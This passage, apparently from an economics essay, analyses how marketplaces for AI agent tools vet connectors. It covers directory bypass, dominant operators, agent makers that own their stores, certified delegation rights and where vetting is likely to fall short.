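A strict directory prevents less harm if people can still install the tools it rejects. In the earlier example, human review cost $100 a listing and prevented $160 of expected loss, so an operator would pay for it only if it bore at least 62.5% of the harm. If a quarter of users install the rejected tools anyway, review prevents only $120 of loss, and the operator would have to bear about 83%. If 40% do, review prevents $96, which is less than it costs.

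Claude users can easily add a connector that isn't in the directory by entering its address. An installed connector can also end up outside the directory without the user doing anything. According to Anthropic, if a developer changes the address in a connector's listing, existing users stay connected to the old address, and Claude starts to show it as a custom connector.

The directory still affects which connectors people come across. Claude recommends connectors when they seem relevant to a conversation, and every connector in the directory is eligible. A developer outside it has to persuade users to find and paste an address. The ability to bypass the directory is therefore a serious weakness for people who already know which tool they want, such as programmers following a tutorial, and a smaller one for people who accept what the agent suggests.

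This also makes light vetting riskier, because Community connectors, which get only a light check, are eligible for recommendations too. Anthropic doesn't require developers to prove that they own the web domain, while the open MCP Registry does require this for servers with a domain in their name.

When a marketplace vets too little, companies can screen tools themselves. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, for example, an owner normally has to add a connector from the directory before employees can use it.

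Being able to bypass a directory limits the damage when it is too strict, because people can still get a good tool that its operator wrongly refused. Preventing bypass would make vetting more effective, but it would also make wrongful refusals more harmful.

### When one marketplace dominates

A dominant operator has less reason to wait for others to search. Suppose the five marketplaces in the shared-discovery example are unequal, and one of them receives $1,200 of the $2,000 benefit. It will pay $1,000 to find the tool by itself because its own benefit exceeds the cost, and the small marketplaces will benefit for free. An operator with half the benefit would only break even.

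But a dominant operator doesn't necessarily choose the right amount of vetting. Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) showed that a monopolist's prices don't reflect how much its more committed customers value quality. The monopolist pays attention to the marginal customer, who is close to leaving, because that customer limits what it can charge, while the best level of quality for society depends on how much the average customer values it.

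Suppose better vetting costs $3 a month per subscriber. The average subscriber would value it at $5, but those close to cancelling would value it at only $1. The operator can raise its price by only $1 without losing anyone, so it would lose $2 on each subscriber and decides against the improvement. Subscribers miss out on better vetting that would be worth, on average, $2 more than it costs.

If the figures are reversed, the subscribers close to cancelling are nervous and would pay $5 for better vetting, while the average subscriber would pay $1. The operator can improve vetting and raise the price by $5 without losing the nervous subscribers. Committed subscribers also stay, but they pay for checks they hardly want. Lefouili and Madio note that in this kind of case a firm provides too much safety, and that liability makes the problem worse.

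Operators could vet agents' tools too little or too much. People who have connected an agent to their mail and bank accounts have the most to lose and are probably the least likely to cancel, which points to too little vetting. But many experienced programmers accept risks that would frighten a newcomer, which points to too much. An operator can avoid some of the distortion by selling stricter vetting separately to companies. A regulator that sets one standard for everybody faces the same difficulty as the operator, because it can't tell from market prices how much the average user values safety.

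The market for listings isn't very concentrated. The largest marketplace that Tang and colleagues studied has 37% of the listings in their study, and nobody knows its share of users. Concentration within each agent matters more. Someone using Claude, for example, sees Anthropic's directory first, however many other marketplaces exist.

### When the agent's maker owns the store

An agent maker has good reason to screen tools well, because harmful ones damage the product it sells. But if it also makes its own tools, or expects to, it gains from rejecting a competitor's tool, and a safety rule is a convenient way to do that.

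Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse a closely related conflict, in which a shopping site or messaging service refuses to let a customer's agent act inside the customer's account. The ban could protect privacy and stop fraud, protect the site's advertising from an agent that ignores ads, or do both. They use the term "delegation right" for a user's right to let an agent do what the user may already do by hand, within set limits and until the user withdraws permission.

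The model has three parties: the user, the agent's maker and the platform that holds the account. Each invests first, and they then bargain over the resulting value. How they divide it depends on what the user and the agent's maker could achieve without the platform's cooperation. Suppose that is worth $600. Under the model's formula for dividing the gains, the user and the agent's maker each get $100 more if the user has a protected right to delegate than if the platform has a veto, and the platform gets $200 less. Under a veto, the user and the agent's maker expect the smaller share, so they invest less in making the agent useful.

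A protected right creates a different problem. The agent's maker spends too little on safety because bargaining leaves it only a third of the benefit and divides the rest between the user and the platform. Zhang and Xu propose a compromise called "certified delegation". The platform must admit any agent that meets verifiable requirements, such as keeping records, respecting limits on traffic and collecting no more data than necessary, but may refuse any other. Their simulations show how this can reduce both problems, but the figures are illustrative and don't measure any real dispute.

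The same reasoning can apply when the agent's maker is the gatekeeper and the tool developer is the outsider. An agent maker would have to list any tool that passed a published test, including one that competed with its own. It could still refuse a tool that failed, as long as it held its own tools to the same standard.

OpenAI bars plugins that transfer money, and it is testing its own checkout feature. The ban protects users from theft, and it would also protect a checkout business if OpenAI built one. The public rules don't show that protecting such a business is the motive. A certification rule would make the motive matter less, because a payment plugin that met the standard would be allowed.

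Certification works only if someone can verify that tools meet the requirements. This is its weak point, because verification is hard while scanners disagree and tools can change after passing. An agent maker can use a vague standard to exclude rivals, but a malicious developer can satisfy one that is too mechanical.

In Xie's model, a platform can raise fees, tighten certification or favour its own products after developers have invested, and developers who expect this invest less. Xie suggests letting developers take a verified record of their work to another platform. For tools, this might be a record of the reviews they have passed, which would save the next marketplace some checking. It would also make it easier for developers to leave, so an agent maker might refuse to provide it.

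### Where vetting is likely to fall short

Aggregators are the most likely to vet too little. They list tools that others list too, so when an aggregator finds a problem with a tool, its rivals get much of the benefit. Most aggregators have no agent of their own whose reputation a bad tool would damage, and users can see how many tools an aggregator offers but not how well it checks them. An aggregator that sells security or serves business customers has more reason to vet carefully, but it would need to show its customers what the extra vetting achieves.

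Leaving vetting to others becomes a problem for an open registry if the marketplaces that copy its entries are aggregators with little reason to check them, because each layer then relies on another to do the vetting.

Agent makers' directories probably don't under-invest in automated scanning, which costs little compared with the revenue they could lose if subscribers left. They are more likely to skimp on human review of updates and obscure tools, which costs more and is less visible to users. They are also the marketplaces most likely to exclude too many tools, particularly those that compete with the agent maker's own products. At ClawHub, a shortage of money limits human review more than competition does.

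Companies that run their own tool catalogues are the least likely to vet too little for their own purposes, because they bear much of the loss from a harmful tool and can stop employees from using tools outside the catalogue. But they warn others too little, since they gain little by sharing what they find.
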